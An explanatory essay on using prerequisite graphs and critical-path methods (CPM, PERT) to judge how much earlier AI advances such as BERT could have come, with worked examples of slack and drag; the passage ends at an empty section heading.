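# Prerequisite graphs and critical paths in the sequencing of AI advances

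## What a prerequisite graph says about an early idea

A prerequisite graph shows which advances had to exist before others could happen. Each advance is a node, a labelled point with a date, and an arrow runs to it from every advance it needs. The graph helps answer questions about timing, especially which later advances would have come earlier, and by how much, if somebody had published an idea six months sooner. In artificial intelligence (AI), the answer bears on how much credit an idea deserves for the speed of the field, and on what difference holding it back would have made.

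If an early idea had arrived six months sooner, the effect would have differed for each later advance. An advance would have come sooner if it had everything else it needed and was waiting only for the idea. If it was waiting for something else, such as faster chips, it would have come when it did. So we can't assume that every later advance would have come six months sooner because researchers build on earlier work, or that none would have because the field was waiting for faster chips or somebody else was about to have the same idea.

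### Two chains that meet

Suppose two friends are opening a café. They take three months to find premises and sign a lease, and five more to fit out the kitchen, so the kitchen is ready at month 8. They also hire a cook at month 2, and she spends four months working out a menu, finishing at month 6. They sell their first meal at month 8, as soon as they have both a kitchen and a menu.

The graph has five nodes: lease, kitchen, cook, menu and first meal. One chain of arrows runs from lease to kitchen to first meal, and the other from cook to menu to first meal. The milestone is the later advance whose date is in question, here the first meal sold to a paying customer. It must be something one can date, so "the café gets going" is too vague. The critical path is the chain that finishes last and so sets the milestone's date, here the lease and the kitchen. The menu has two months of slack, so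 it could have been ready as late as month 8 without delaying the first meal.

| Change | Menu finished | First meal sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | Month 8 |
| Cook hired one month earlier | Month 5 | Month 8 |
| Lease signed one month earlier | Month 6 | Month 7 |
| Lease signed three months earlier | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Lease three months earlier and cook one month earlier | Month 5 | Month 5 |

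Hiring the cook a month earlier brings the menu forward by a month but doesn't bring the first meal forward at all, so neither quick answer is right, even for a café. Getting the lease a month earlier does bring the first meal forward by a month. But getting it three months earlier brings the meal forward by only two, because the kitchen is then ready at month 5 and sits unused until the menu is ready. Those two months are the lease's drag, the most by which the milestone can come forward if only that prerequisite comes earlier. To open any sooner, the friends have to hire the cook earlier as well.

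A project can have several critical paths at once, according to eCampusOntario's textbook *Fundamental Scheduling Procedures*. A delay on any of them delays the whole project, but finishing only one of them early doesn't make the project finish sooner. If the kitchen and menu had both been due at month 8, having just one of them earlier would have saved the friends no time.

A step gates a milestone if its date sets the milestone's date, and it is necessary if no route to the milestone exists without it. The lease gated the first meal, but that does not mean it was necessary. The friends might have bought a food van instead and, after waiting for delivery, made their first sale from it at month 10. Losing the lease would then have delayed the first sale by two months rather than ended the business. The menu was necessary, because nobody can sell a meal without settling what to cook, but it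 lay finished for two months and so did not gate the meal. People who call an idea indispensable usually mean that it was necessary, while the question about six months concerns gating.

### Where the method comes from

Engineers worked out this kind of reasoning in the late 1950s for chemical plants and missiles. Around Christmas 1956, the chemical company DuPont asked one of its engineers, Morgan Walker, to see what he could do about scheduling. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* that Walker took the problem in January 1957 to Remington Rand, which leased DuPont a computer, and that the mathematician James Kelley put it into mathematical form there. The result was the critical path method (CPM).

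*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) defines a job as critical if the most time available for it equals the time it takes. Delaying a critical job delays the whole project by a comparable amount. The paper calls the other jobs "floaters" and their slack "float". For the first live test, six DuPont engineers drew up a network for the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, with 393 jobs and 156 restraints from designs and deliveries. About 10% of the jobs were critical. Only seven deliveries were critical, and the company's regular schedulers, working separately, had left three of them off their own list.

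The calculation also showed that the plant could be ready two months sooner at no extra cost, and another two months sooner for 1% more in variable direct cost. DuPont did not run the job by the new schedules, so the savings were only calculated, and Kelley and Walker acknowledged that the first two months might be error or padding in the original estimate. Kelley and colleagues, who had a stake in the result, reported that in a later trial the method cut the average downtime for overhauls at DuPont's Louisville plant by about 25%.

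There is no reason to expect the 10% figure in a research field. The three missed deliveries are more relevant, because people who knew the trade well and were looking for the items that would delay the job still misidentified them without a network to calculate from.

The US Navy arrived at nearly the same method for its Polaris missile. Its project, PERT (Program Evaluation Research Task), began in January 1958 with people from Lockheed and the consultants Booz, Allen & Hamilton, and the team had issued a report by July. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) contains a worked example in which two chains of work lead to the same event. The first chain is expected to reach an earlier event in week 47, with 11 weeks of work to follow, and the second in week 70, with 15 weeks to follow. The event that needs both can therefore occur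 in week 85 at the earliest. The first chain is ready by week 58, which gives it 27 weeks of slack, so finishing it half a year sooner would only have lengthened the wait. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) brought the method to a wider public.

The Navy team came up with the name "critical path", which Kelley had been calling the "main chain". According to one rumor, the Navy's Special Projects Office was in touch with DuPont as early as April 1957, but Kelley and Walker knew of no such contact and said they had not heard of PERT before early 1959. Two mathematicians at DuPont had also proposed a computer scheme for scheduling in December 1956, and Walker thought that many people might have invented CPM given the chance. If he was right, CPM is a small example of an idea whose early arrival would have changed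 only some of what followed. DuPont could have had its schedules half a year sooner, but the Navy would probably still have started in January 1958.

In Kelley and Walker's diagrams, each arrow is a job and the junctions are events. In the Navy's version the nodes are also events, but an arrow stands for all the work between one event and the next, perhaps by several contractors. A prerequisite graph of AI advances is closer to the Navy's kind, with laboratories in place of contractors. A complaint that the Navy Special Projects Office made about its existing charts also applies to such a graph. Milestones on those charts used words like "evaluate" and "test", which left wide latitude over when anyone had reached them.

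### What is different about research

The Navy team gave three reasons why a research programme is harder to schedule than a building: the work is partly intellectual, pioneering work has few precedents to estimate from, and unpredictable results force frequent changes of plan. Nobody planned the prerequisite graph of AI research as a whole, which also lacks the director and agreed objective that Polaris had.

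Builders know the arrows before work begins. In Kelley and Walker's example, they must put up forms before they can pour concrete. In the history of a research field, somebody has to draw the arrows afterwards from papers and participants' memories, and any arrow may be wrong. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), an early attempt at this kind of history, traces five innovations, including the video tape recorder and oral contraceptives, through the key scientific events behind them. A contractor normally starts work when the materials arrive, but a published idea can lie unused for years, so most of the time between a prerequisite and the advance that needed it may be waiting.

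The durations of the steps are also uncertain. The Navy asked its engineers for an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic estimate of how long each step would take, and turned these into probabilities. In its worked example, the final event was scheduled for week 82 but expected in week 92, which left a 5% chance of finishing on time. Kelley and Walker could calculate the spread of possible dates, but they had no satisfactory measure of how critical a job was when durations were uncertain. They called the difficulty partly philosophical. Part of it is that you can't tell which chain of steps will finish last if you don't know how long the chains will take. *The Convergence Technique*, a paper on planning two research programmes of the National Cancer Institute, gave up on tight networks and sharp completion dates.

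Hindsight removes only some of this uncertainty. The dates of past advances are mostly on record, so one can see how long a step took. But one can only guess how long the same step would have taken if it had started earlier, with the computers and people available then.

In an ordinary project network, an event cannot occur until all the work leading to it is complete. Research problems often have more than one solution, so Eisner (1962), in *A Generalized Network Approach to the Planning and Scheduling of a Research Project*, added "decision boxes" to the PERT network. At each box, the planner lists alternative ways of doing a research task and estimates how likely the project is to follow each, which yields a ranking of the possible outcomes by probability. A prerequisite graph can similarly include substitutes, which are other ideas that would have met the same need, perhaps later or less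 well. Without them, every idea in the graph looks necessary.

### The AI terms

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict missing or upcoming text.

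Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Compute is more a resource than an idea, and resources also caused trouble for early planners. One of Kelley and Walker's schedules called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to 8 lengthened the critical path by about 20%.

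Before the transformer, the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from the 1990s. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text one step at a time and updates a memory at each step. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a computer cannot work on all the positions in a text at once.

Attention lets a network draw directly on other positions in the text. For each position, the network calculates how much weight to give the others and combines their contents using those weights. Researchers used attention with recurrent networks before the transformer existed, so attention and the transformer belong in separate nodes. The transformer, a network design introduced in 2017, relates all the positions through attention and drops the step-by-step reading of recurrent networks, so training can process the positions in parallel.

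Pre-training is the first stage in making a modern language model, when the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. A scaling recipe is a rule for dividing a growing compute budget between model size and training data. Developers need such a rule because, on a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it receives, so it may not answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example answers that people have written or chosen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of several answers is better, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. People disagree about how far RLHF was a prerequisite for chat assistants.

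Developers of chat assistants have commonly run these stages in the order given here, with pre-training first and RLHF last. That is the order of steps in making one model. An arrow between two of the methods in a prerequisite graph needs different evidence, showing that people could not have developed the later method, or not by the date they did, without the earlier one.

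## Choosing a milestone and finding its prerequisites

To draw a prerequisite graph for a past advance, you define a milestone, list everything it might have needed, remove what it could have done without, and date the rest. You define the milestone first because its wording determines what you can remove.

BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in October 2018, is a convenient example. The researchers hid some words in a large collection of text and trained the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. With a little further training, the same model could do many language tasks.

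### From the milestone to the dates

A good milestone for language models would be that some research group publishes a single pre-trained network which, after brief further training for each task, beats the previous best results on most of a named set of language tests. Anyone can date this from the published scores, and a rival team could have reached it with a different design. "Language models become useful" is too vague to date, while "Google publishes BERT" would make everything that Google's team happened to use look like a prerequisite.

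In *SCIPATHS*, Chamoun, Chi and colleagues (2026) gave a similar rule to the researchers who labelled their examples. The labellers had to describe what each target was, its key property and what it made possible, leaving out the product's name where possible. For example, "The DiaASQ benchmark and dataset" failed the rule, while a description of a test for understanding opinions across several turns of a dialogue passed.

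The first list of candidate prerequisites should be longer than the final one. A paper's references are the obvious place to look, but they often leave out the chips, software and text collections the work relied on. The roles that Chamoun and colleagues used to classify prerequisites can serve as a checklist: methods, ways of framing the problem, source material for datasets, training data, an existing model to start from, ways of measuring success, and software or infrastructure. Compute is not listed separately and is easy to forget.

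The next step is to apply the deletion test to each candidate by judging whether anyone would still have reached the milestone in this form without it. If not, the candidate gets an arrow. If someone would have reached the milestone just as soon, the candidate gets no arrow, however prominently the paper cites it. If someone would have reached the milestone later or less well by other means, the arrow stays, with those means noted beside it as a substitute.

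The result of the deletion test depends on the phrase "in this form". BERT as Google published it consists largely of transformer parts, so it could not exist without the transformer. The test-score milestone is less clear, because a team using recurrent networks might have reached it later. The deletion test therefore identifies the prerequisites of the route actually taken. To call the transformer necessary, you would have to rule out every other route, and nobody can do that from the BERT paper.

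The date for each advance should be when the people who went on to reach the milestone could first have used it. That can be well after publication if the paper omits details, nobody has released working code, or computers are still too slow. It can also be before publication, because the laboratory that invents a method has it first. An advance may therefore need one date for the laboratory that invented it and another for everyone else.

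CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on graphics chips, shows how much the choice of milestone can matter. *Why are we living the age of AI applications right now?* (Pitkaranta, 2025) dates it to 2006 in one passage and to its 2007 release in another. Either date is defensible in a general history, but in a study of what a six-month shift would have changed, the gap between the dates may be larger than the shift itself.

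### Extracting the arrows from papers

Listing and testing prerequisites by hand is slow. Two projects published in 2026 tried to do it systematically. One used a language model to read papers in bulk, and the other relied on a handful of experts.

Jansen (2026), in *The Scientific Contribution Graph*, covers 655,000 open-access papers from computer science, medicine, physics and other fields. The graph contains 6 million contributions, which may be methods, datasets, findings or anything else a paper adds, and 36 million arrows between them. Jansen's program built it in repeated rounds of four steps:

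1. It picked the next papers to read. It began with about 120,000 papers on language processing, then kept adding the missing papers that those already in the graph cited most often.
2. A language model read each paper and listed its contributions, about nine on average.
3. For each contribution, the model listed what it had required, about six items on average, with an explanation and a reference for each.
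4. The model went through the contributions of each cited paper, chose the one or ones that matched the item, and the program drew an arrow.

This took more than 40 calls to the model for a typical paper and cost roughly $80,000 in computing.

Jansen checked small samples by hand. The program found 91% of the 163 contributions that he identified in 25 papers, and a second expert's check of a partly different set gave 94%. For another 25 contributions, the program listed 149 prerequisites. Jansen judged 10 (7%) to be wrong, mostly because the link was weak or ran in the wrong direction. The program also missed nine prerequisites that he found.

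Two other language models then checked 250 of the finished arrows against the text of the citing papers. GPT-5.5 rejected 4% and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 12%, but only 3% were rejected by both. If errors fall at random, a chain of five arrows has about an 80% chance of containing none at GPT-5.5's rejection rate and about a 53% chance at Claude Sonnet 5's.

Those rates would be tolerable for mapping which fields draw on which. They are more worrying for dating a milestone, because it can't be reached until the last of its prerequisites is. A single false arrow from a late advance can change the estimated date, even when ten from early advances might not.

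The paper's worked example traces BERT's prerequisites three steps back in the graph. The model split the BERT paper into 12 contributions, including the network design, for which it listed seven direct prerequisites. It labeled each prerequisite "core" or "peripheral", where "peripheral" means valid but less direct.

| Prerequisite of BERT's design | Label | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer's encoder, the half that reads text | Core | Transformer paper, 2017 |
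| A method of splitting words into pieces | Core | Google translation paper, 2016 |
| The finding that models reading in one direction miss context | Core | An OpenAI report and the paper on a model called ELMo, both 2018 |
| Training on hidden words | Peripheral | The BERT paper itself |
| Training to tell whether one sentence follows another | Peripheral | The BERT paper itself |
| Large text collections and compute | Peripheral | The BERT paper itself |
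| Techniques for stable training | Peripheral | A 2016 paper on one of them |

The deletion test would rank these items differently. The sixth item is labeled "peripheral" even though, according to its explanation, a network this deep requires massive data and compute. The finding about one-directional models, which explains why the Google team wanted a new design, is labeled "core".

Part of the trouble is that the node is a design, and writing down a design requires no data. Training a network that beats everyone else's test scores does require data, so the two milestones have different prerequisites even though they come from the same paper.

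The record also dates BERT to 2019, the year of the conference, although the Google team posted the paper in October 2018. That discrepancy alone could hide a six-month effect.

Chamoun and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale. Five machine-learning researchers produced 262 pathways, each consisting of one target contribution and its prerequisites. The targets came from papers at four leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and had to have been used or extended in later papers. An item counted as a prerequisite only if removing it would have made the target impossible in its claimed form, which is the deletion test in slightly different words. To apply it, the researchers imagined having to produce the target tomorrow and asked what they would still be missing. Each pathway usually took 45 to 60 minutes.

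Even with a shared rulebook, the annotators did not always draw the same arrows. In a trial on eight papers, two annotators both listed, on average, 74.1% of the items that either had listed. Most disagreements were about how finely to divide the work, such as whether to list a minor component separately. When two annotators listed the same item, they agreed 90.3% of the time on where it came from. Historians without a rulebook would presumably agree less, so when a conclusion depends on a single arrow, a second person should draw the graph independently.

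The team also tested whether language models could identify the prerequisites from a description of the target, without seeing the paper. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.189 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong items. It found about a quarter of the experts' items. With a more lenient judge of matches, its score rose to about 0.33.

Gemini was best at naming an existing model that the target had started from, finding 46% of these, and worst at naming core methods, finding 12%. Newer models may do better, but a prerequisite graph of AI is mostly about methods, so a graph drawn this way would have missed most of the important prerequisites.

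### What is missing for questions about timing

Neither resource is enough to work out what six months would have changed. An arrow from the transformer to BERT shows that one used the other. The publication dates give the time between them, but not how much of that time the Google team spent working on BERT and how much passed while the idea was unused.

The graphs also can't represent substitutes, because every arrow into a node marks something required, and there is no way to show that either of two advances would be enough. Chamoun and colleagues come closer, because they record each need separately from the earlier work that met it. For example, an annotator might write that a system needed a way to turn images into a form a language model can use, then name the paper that supplied one. An annotator can link several papers to one need, or leave the need "unmapped" if no single paper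 fits. This format could accommodate substitutes, but the annotators were recording where a team's components came from and did not look for alternatives that would have worked.

Papers are a poor source for alternative methods because authors explain how they did something and seldom list other ways they could have done it. The café's records would likewise contain the lease but not the food van that the friends never bought. Chamoun and colleagues acknowledge that several breakdowns of a target may be valid, and they present each pathway as one plausible account.

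### Expert maps of routes to human-level AI

Another approach is to ask experts about routes that nobody has taken yet. In October 2009, a group met at the University of Tennessee to draw a roadmap to artificial general intelligence, a system with the full breadth of human mental abilities. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) explain that a technology roadmap normally runs from a known starting point to a desired result, but at first they had agreed on neither. They made full human ability the destination. Existing approaches to building such a system all began from different places, so they looked to child development for the starting point.

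The group then placed seven test scenarios on a grid whose axes came from the developmental psychologists Piaget and Vygotsky. The scenarios included learning to play unfamiliar video games, learning what a preschool child learns, understanding a written text, and doing ordinary paid jobs. These nodes had a rough order, based on the level of development each required, but the group drew no specific routes between them.

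Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, sharply criticised the result. Only 13 experts had taken part. The organisers had chosen them because they worked mainly on human-level AI (HLAI), and the experts tended to favour roadmaps that suited their own research. The organisers struggled to get agreement on much, and ended up comparing the goal to a mountain with many paths up it, where it is hard to tell which path is easiest until you reach the top.

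By 2019, according to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, progress in games and language had put more than half of the 2009 map in question, although they warned against taking that as a measure of progress towards human-level AI. Language models could already manage elementary reading comprehension, which the map had placed above preschool learning. Children learn in that order, but a network trained on text doesn't have to learn to stack blocks before it reads, so the order was an untested assumption about machines.

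Gruetzemacher and Paradice noted that nobody had yet drawn the paths to human-level AI as a directed graph. They proposed workshops of roughly 20 people, who would typically produce 30 to 50 linked scenarios, and diagrams in which each arrow is weighted by the strength of the influence. They also suggested surveying experts online and building a wiki of proposed designs. Their paper contains no finished map.

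Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, had the more practical aim of giving the public and governments early warning of major advances. They criticized surveys of AI experts because a list of predicted dates cannot show why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. They proposed that experts identify milestones on the way to some important event, work together to draw the dependencies between them, and then pick out the milestones that many others depend on. They called those milestones canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. One past example they gave is training networks with many layers, which arguably laid the foundation for unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. They described the method as a prototype and deliberately left its details open.

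A canary is not necessarily a gate. The friends with the café would have needed a bank account to pay rent, wages and suppliers, so the account has more arrows leaving it than anything else in their graph. But opening it two months sooner would not have let them sell a meal any earlier.

The same goes for scores from Jansen's graph. About 33,000 later contributions lie within five arrows of retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. That figure is good evidence that people found the method useful, but it doesn't show whether any of those contributions had been held up for lack of the method, or how soon somebody would have thought of something similar.

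### Common errors in drawing the arrows

The easiest mistake to make is probably to assume that a cited work was a prerequisite. Researchers also cite earlier work as background, for comparison, or because everybody else cites it. Chamoun and colleagues had to filter citations before choosing their targets, keeping those where the later paper had used or extended the earlier one. In their guidelines, they warn annotators against picking a study because it is famous and against including a test used only to compare a paper's system with others.

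One such arrow can affect conclusions about BERT's timing. If you accept Jansen's arrow to BERT from the finding that models reading in one direction miss context, the newest ideas BERT needed date from 2018, the year it appeared. You would then conclude that BERT might have come sooner if OpenAI and the ELMo team had published sooner.

If nobody had published the finding, a team could still have hidden words in a text and trained a transformer to fill them in, because nothing in the design uses the finding. The deletion test therefore removes the arrow, which leaves the transformer, from 2017, as the newest outside idea among the core prerequisites. Something else must then explain the wait, perhaps compute, the months the work took, or the fact that nobody had yet thought of training a transformer on hidden words.

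The two 2018 papers may still be prerequisites. They may have prompted the Google team to start, though only the people involved could say. They had also shown that pre-training on ordinary text improved results across many tasks. That result is a better candidate for an arrow than the finding in the record, so the record may have the right papers but the wrong contribution.

Nodes can also be too coarse. Pitkaranta starts from an application that a four-year-old uses to make illustrated bedtime stories, and traces it back to five factors: computing hardware, the web, mobile phones, cloud computing and breakthroughs in AI research. The last combines neural networks, the standard method of training them and the transformer, which appeared decades apart. All five factors easily pass the deletion test. Without computers, for example, there would be no such application. But nobody can say what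 it would mean for "computing hardware" to arrive six months early, so the graph can't be used to answer the question.

Dividing the work too finely causes a different problem. In Jansen's graph, about a third of the prerequisites come from the same paper as the contribution that needs them. For example, training on hidden words and BERT's network design are separate nodes, although one team developed them together and published them on the same day. Changing the date of one but not the other describes a history that could hardly have happened. A sensible rule is to split a node only if its parts became usable at different times or had different substitutes.

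Hindsight is harder to guard against. If you start from a success and work backwards, as *TRACES* did with its five innovations, you find only the advances that led to it. Jansen's program has a similar bias, since it adds the most-cited papers first. Hindsight also makes the prerequisites look more obvious than they were at the time.

Chamoun and colleagues have some indirect evidence of this. They gave a language model the target paper, evidence of how others had later used it, and worked examples, then used a second pass to choose the best answer. The result scored about 0.6 against the experts' lists, while the best score from the description alone was 0.189. This gap is only suggestive, because the two tests used different samples and different amounts of help. It fits the common experience that the ingredients of an idea are much easier to list once somebody has written it up. One partial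 remedy is to read what rival teams were trying before the milestone and what they thought was holding them up.

Unpublished engineering work, such as cleaning the training text, keeping hundreds of chips working together and finding out why a training run failed, leaves no citation. Companies may have commercial reasons not to describe how they did it. Published work can also be missing from the graph. The OpenAI report in BERT's record has no node to connect to, because Jansen's program either had not reached it or could not get the full text.

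If unpublished engineering took up the last eight months before a milestone, leaving it out of the graph amounts to assuming it took no time. The graph will then have an eight-month gap after the last published idea, and a reader could mistakenly conclude that the idea was the bottleneck or that the field waited for no reason. Chamoun and colleagues' "unmapped" entries suggest a better approach, which is to enter the engineering as its own node, with no paper attached and a range of dates based on what the participants remember.

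## Working out how far a milestone moves

Once a prerequisite graph has nodes, arrows and dates, you can work out the effect of changing any date with one rule. Each advance arrives when its last prerequisite arrives plus its own duration, which is the time it originally took once all its prerequisites were available. You start with the advances that have no prerequisites in the graph and follow the arrows to the milestone. To find out how far an earlier idea would have moved the milestone, you give the idea its earlier date, repeat the calculation and compare the milestone's two dates.

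Kelley and Walker used almost the same rule to schedule DuPont's plant, but they attached durations to arrows instead of advances. For each arrow leading to an event, they added the arrow's duration to the date of the event it came from. The largest total gave the new event's date. Their version is better when an advance takes longer to follow from one prerequisite than from another. For example, a model might come eight months after new chips but ten months after a new method, because the laboratory has to write software for the method before training. In the example below, each advance has a single duration, so both versions give the same dates.

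The rule assumes that a step would have taken just as long if it had started at another time. For now, we also assume that no substitutes exist and that we know every date exactly.

### Six invented advances

Suppose a field is on its way to building a chat assistant, with months counted from an arbitrary start. Somebody publishes a new network architecture in month 24, and other researchers take 12 months to turn it into a training recipe. Chips fast enough for a large model go on sale in month 40. Once a laboratory has both the recipe and the chips, it takes 8 months to produce the large model. Another group publishes a method of training on human feedback in month 30. Building the assistant takes 6 months once the large model and the feedback method both exist.

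| Advance | Prerequisites in the graph | Own duration | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | None | Not needed | Month 24 |
| Recipe | Architecture | 12 months | Month 36 |
| Chips | None | Not needed | Month 40 |
| Large model | Recipe, chips | 8 months | Month 48 |
| Feedback method | None | Not needed | Month 30 |
| Assistant | Large model, feedback method | 6 months | Month 54 |

The laboratory has the recipe in month 36 but can't start on the large model until the chips arrive four months later. The critical path therefore runs from the chips to the large model to the assistant. The feedback method has 18 months of slack, because nobody can use it for the assistant before month 48.

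| Change | Recipe | Large model | Assistant | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 36 | Month 48 | Month 54 | None |
| Architecture 6 months early | Month 30 | Month 48 | Month 54 | None |
| Chips 6 months early | Month 36 | Month 44 | Month 50 | 4 months sooner |
| Both 6 months early | Month 30 | Month 42 | Month 48 | 6 months sooner |
| Architecture 6 months late | Month 42 | Month 50 | Month 56 | 2 months later |
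| Feedback method 18 months late | Month 36 | Month 48 | Month 54 | None |

The assistant depends on the architecture, but publishing the architecture six months sooner would not bring the assistant forward. The recipe would be ready in month 30 instead of month 36, but the chips would still not arrive until month 40. Getting the chips six months sooner, in month 34, would bring the assistant forward by only four months, because the recipe isn't ready until month 36. To gain all six months, the field would also need the architecture at least two months sooner.

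Getting the architecture six months earlier would not change when the assistant arrives, although getting it six months later would delay the assistant by two months. It is therefore a mistake, though an easy one, to estimate how long the field would have been held up without an idea and assume that having the idea earlier would have sped things up by the same amount. In this graph, that would predict a two-month speedup when there is none.

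Now suppose the graph left out the chips. The recipe would become the large model's only prerequisite, and the model would seem to have taken 12 months instead of 8. Every date in the graph would still match the history. But if the architecture came six months early, you would calculate that the assistant also came six months early, when the right answer is zero. You can't check that a graph is complete by seeing whether it reproduces the dates, because you worked out the durations from those dates.

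### A formula for slack and drag

You can get the same answers from path lengths, without recalculating the whole graph. The length of a path here is the date of its first advance plus the durations of all the later ones. The path from the architecture to the assistant is 24 + 12 + 8 + 6 = 50 months long, and the path from the chips is 40 + 8 + 6 = 54 months long.

For any idea, let P be the length of the longest path to the milestone that goes through the idea, and K the length of the longest path that avoids it. The milestone's date, T, is the larger of P and K.

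If the idea comes d months sooner, every path through it gets d months shorter and every other path stays the same. The milestone's new date is the larger of P − d and K. For an idea on the critical path, P equals T, so the milestone moves from T to the larger of T − d and K. In other words:

months gained = the smaller of d and T − K

For an idea off the critical path, K equals T, so T − K is zero and the formula correctly gives no gain. For the chips, T is 54 and K is 50, so having them six months sooner gains four months, the smaller of 6 and 4.

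If the idea comes d months late instead, the longest path through it grows to P + d. The milestone slips only if this is more than T, so:

months lost = d − (T − P), or zero if that is negative

T − P is the idea's slack, and T − K is the limit on its drag. At least one of the two is always zero, because either P or K equals T.

| Advance | P | K | Slack for the assistant | Drag on the assistant |
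|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 50 | 54 | 4 months | 0 |
| Recipe | 50 | 54 | 4 months | 0 |
| Chips | 54 | 50 | 0 | 4 months |
| Large model | 54 | 36 | 0 | 8 months |
| Feedback method | 36 | 54 | 18 months | 0 |

For the large model, T − K is 18 months but the drag is only 8. If nothing else changes, the recipe and the chips keep their dates, so the model can't arrive before month 40 even if the laboratory builds it instantly. An advance with prerequisites in the graph can arrive earlier by at most its own duration. Kelley and Walker would have set a lower limit, because they gave each job a "crash duration", the shortest time in which anyone could do it at any price.

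Kelley and Walker found slack by working backwards from the end. For the assistant to arrive in month 54, the large model must exist by month 48, the recipe and the chips by month 40, and the architecture by month 28. The architecture came in month 24, which leaves it four months of slack. The recipe shares those four months, so if the architecture comes three months late, the recipe has one month left. They called this kind of slack "total float", and used "free float" for how late a job can be without delaying the next event. The architecture has no free float, because any delay to it delays the recipe.

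The formula also reduces what you have to find out about a real case. Suppose you want to tell what six months would have changed. If all the other chains would have been finished one year or two years before the milestone, the gain is six months either way. You need precise dates for the other chains only when they finished within six months of the milestone.

An idea has a different P and K for each milestone, so the same idea can gate one milestone and have slack for another. The architecture gates the recipe because every path to the recipe goes through it, so each month gained on the architecture is a month gained on the recipe. But the architecture has four months of slack for the large model and the assistant. Two historians could therefore both have their dates right and still disagree about whether an architecture "held up the field", because one was thinking of the methods that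 came straight after it and the other of a product built years later.

### When two paths tie

Suppose the chips had arrived in month 36, together with the recipe. The large model would then come in month 44 and the assistant in month 50, and there would be two critical paths of equal length. As with the café's kitchen and menu, bringing forward only the architecture or only the chips would not make the assistant arrive sooner, but a delay to either would delay it. Bringing both forward by six months would bring the assistant forward by six months.

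In a tie like this, the assistant has to wait for both the architecture and the chips, and neither has any drag. A late architecture would have delayed the assistant, but an early one would not have brought it forward, so people's view of how much the architecture mattered will depend on which case they consider. The large model lies on both paths and keeps its drag, so building it a month faster would still bring the assistant forward by a month.

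*Linear programming*, a scheduling paper published by the Project Management Institute, notes that shortening activities on several parallel paths at once may be worthwhile, but that choosing them becomes overwhelming in a project with several hundred activities. Kelley and Walker's computer program handled this by finding, at each stage, the cheapest set of activities to shorten that included at least one on every critical path. As the project got shorter, more activities became critical and the set had to change. No one in a research field can choose such a set and speed up everything in it. If two unrelated ideas had both come six months sooner, the reason would have been luck or a common cause, such as more funding.

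Joint effects also make it hard to divide the credit. In the original example, an earlier architecture alone gains nothing, earlier chips alone gain four months, and the two together gain six. The architecture adds two months if you bring the chips forward first, and the chips add six if you bring the architecture forward first. Averaging over the two orders gives the architecture one month and the chips five. This average is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't predict what either change would have done by itself.

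### Jobs that compete for the same people

So far, bringing forward an idea that is not on the critical path, with nothing else changed, has not moved the milestone, and bringing forward an idea with no chain of arrows leading to an advance has not changed that advance's date. Both results can fail if the same researchers work on more than one thing.

Suppose a team spends 10 months on one job and then 12 months on an unrelated one, finishing in month 22. If the team already has the first job's result at the start, it can begin the second job immediately and finish in month 12. The second result then comes 10 months sooner, even though it doesn't depend on the first.

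A defender of the method can reply that the graph was missing an arrow. The same team did both jobs and couldn't start the second until it had finished the first, so you can draw a resource link between them. The dating rule then gives 10 + 12 = 22 months for the history as it happened and 0 + 12 = 12 months if somebody supplies the first result. Drawing the link is quite practical for a past advance, because the participants can often tell you who was working on what.

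I would accept the reply, but the link records only one way the team could have spent its time.

If somebody gives the team the first result, the team may build on it before starting the second job. If that takes eight months, the team finishes the second job in month 20, only two months sooner than it otherwise would have. The team might also have done the two jobs in the opposite order from the start, finishing the 12-month job in month 12 and the other in month 22.

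Kelley and Walker advised against drawing such links. If three jobs share one crew, the crew can do them in six different orders, each with its own diagram. With ten such sets of jobs, there are more than 60 million possible diagrams, and drawing one hides the others. Kelley and Walker preferred to calculate the dates first as if there were enough people for everything. They then checked how many people the schedule required and moved the jobs that had slack, starting with those that had the least. A historian can do something similar by leaving the links out at first and then checking whether any group of people would have to do two jobs at the same time.

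A resource link also means something different from the other arrows. The second job doesn't need the first by the deletion test, since removing the first would make the second come sooner. The link should therefore look different in the diagram, or readers will mistake the first result for a prerequisite of the second.

It also matters how the idea arrived early. If an outsider supplies it, the team has more time for other work, but if the team finishes it sooner by borrowing people from another project, that project will probably finish later. To work out the effect of having an idea six months sooner, you therefore need to know who did the work and what they would otherwise have been doing.

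What people do while they wait can also change how far a milestone moves. In the six-advance example, the laboratory had the recipe for four months before the chips arrived. Suppose its engineers use that time to start writing the software for the large model. The software takes six months, so they finish it in month 42. Training takes another six months, so the large model still arrives in month 48.

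But the longest path now runs through the architecture, recipe and software, and the chips have two months of slack. If the architecture comes six months early, the software is ready in month 36, but training can't start until the chips arrive in month 40, so the assistant comes in month 52, two months sooner. Both versions fit the same publication dates. To choose between them, you would have to know what the engineers were doing between months 36 and 42.

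### Steps that more researchers cannot shorten

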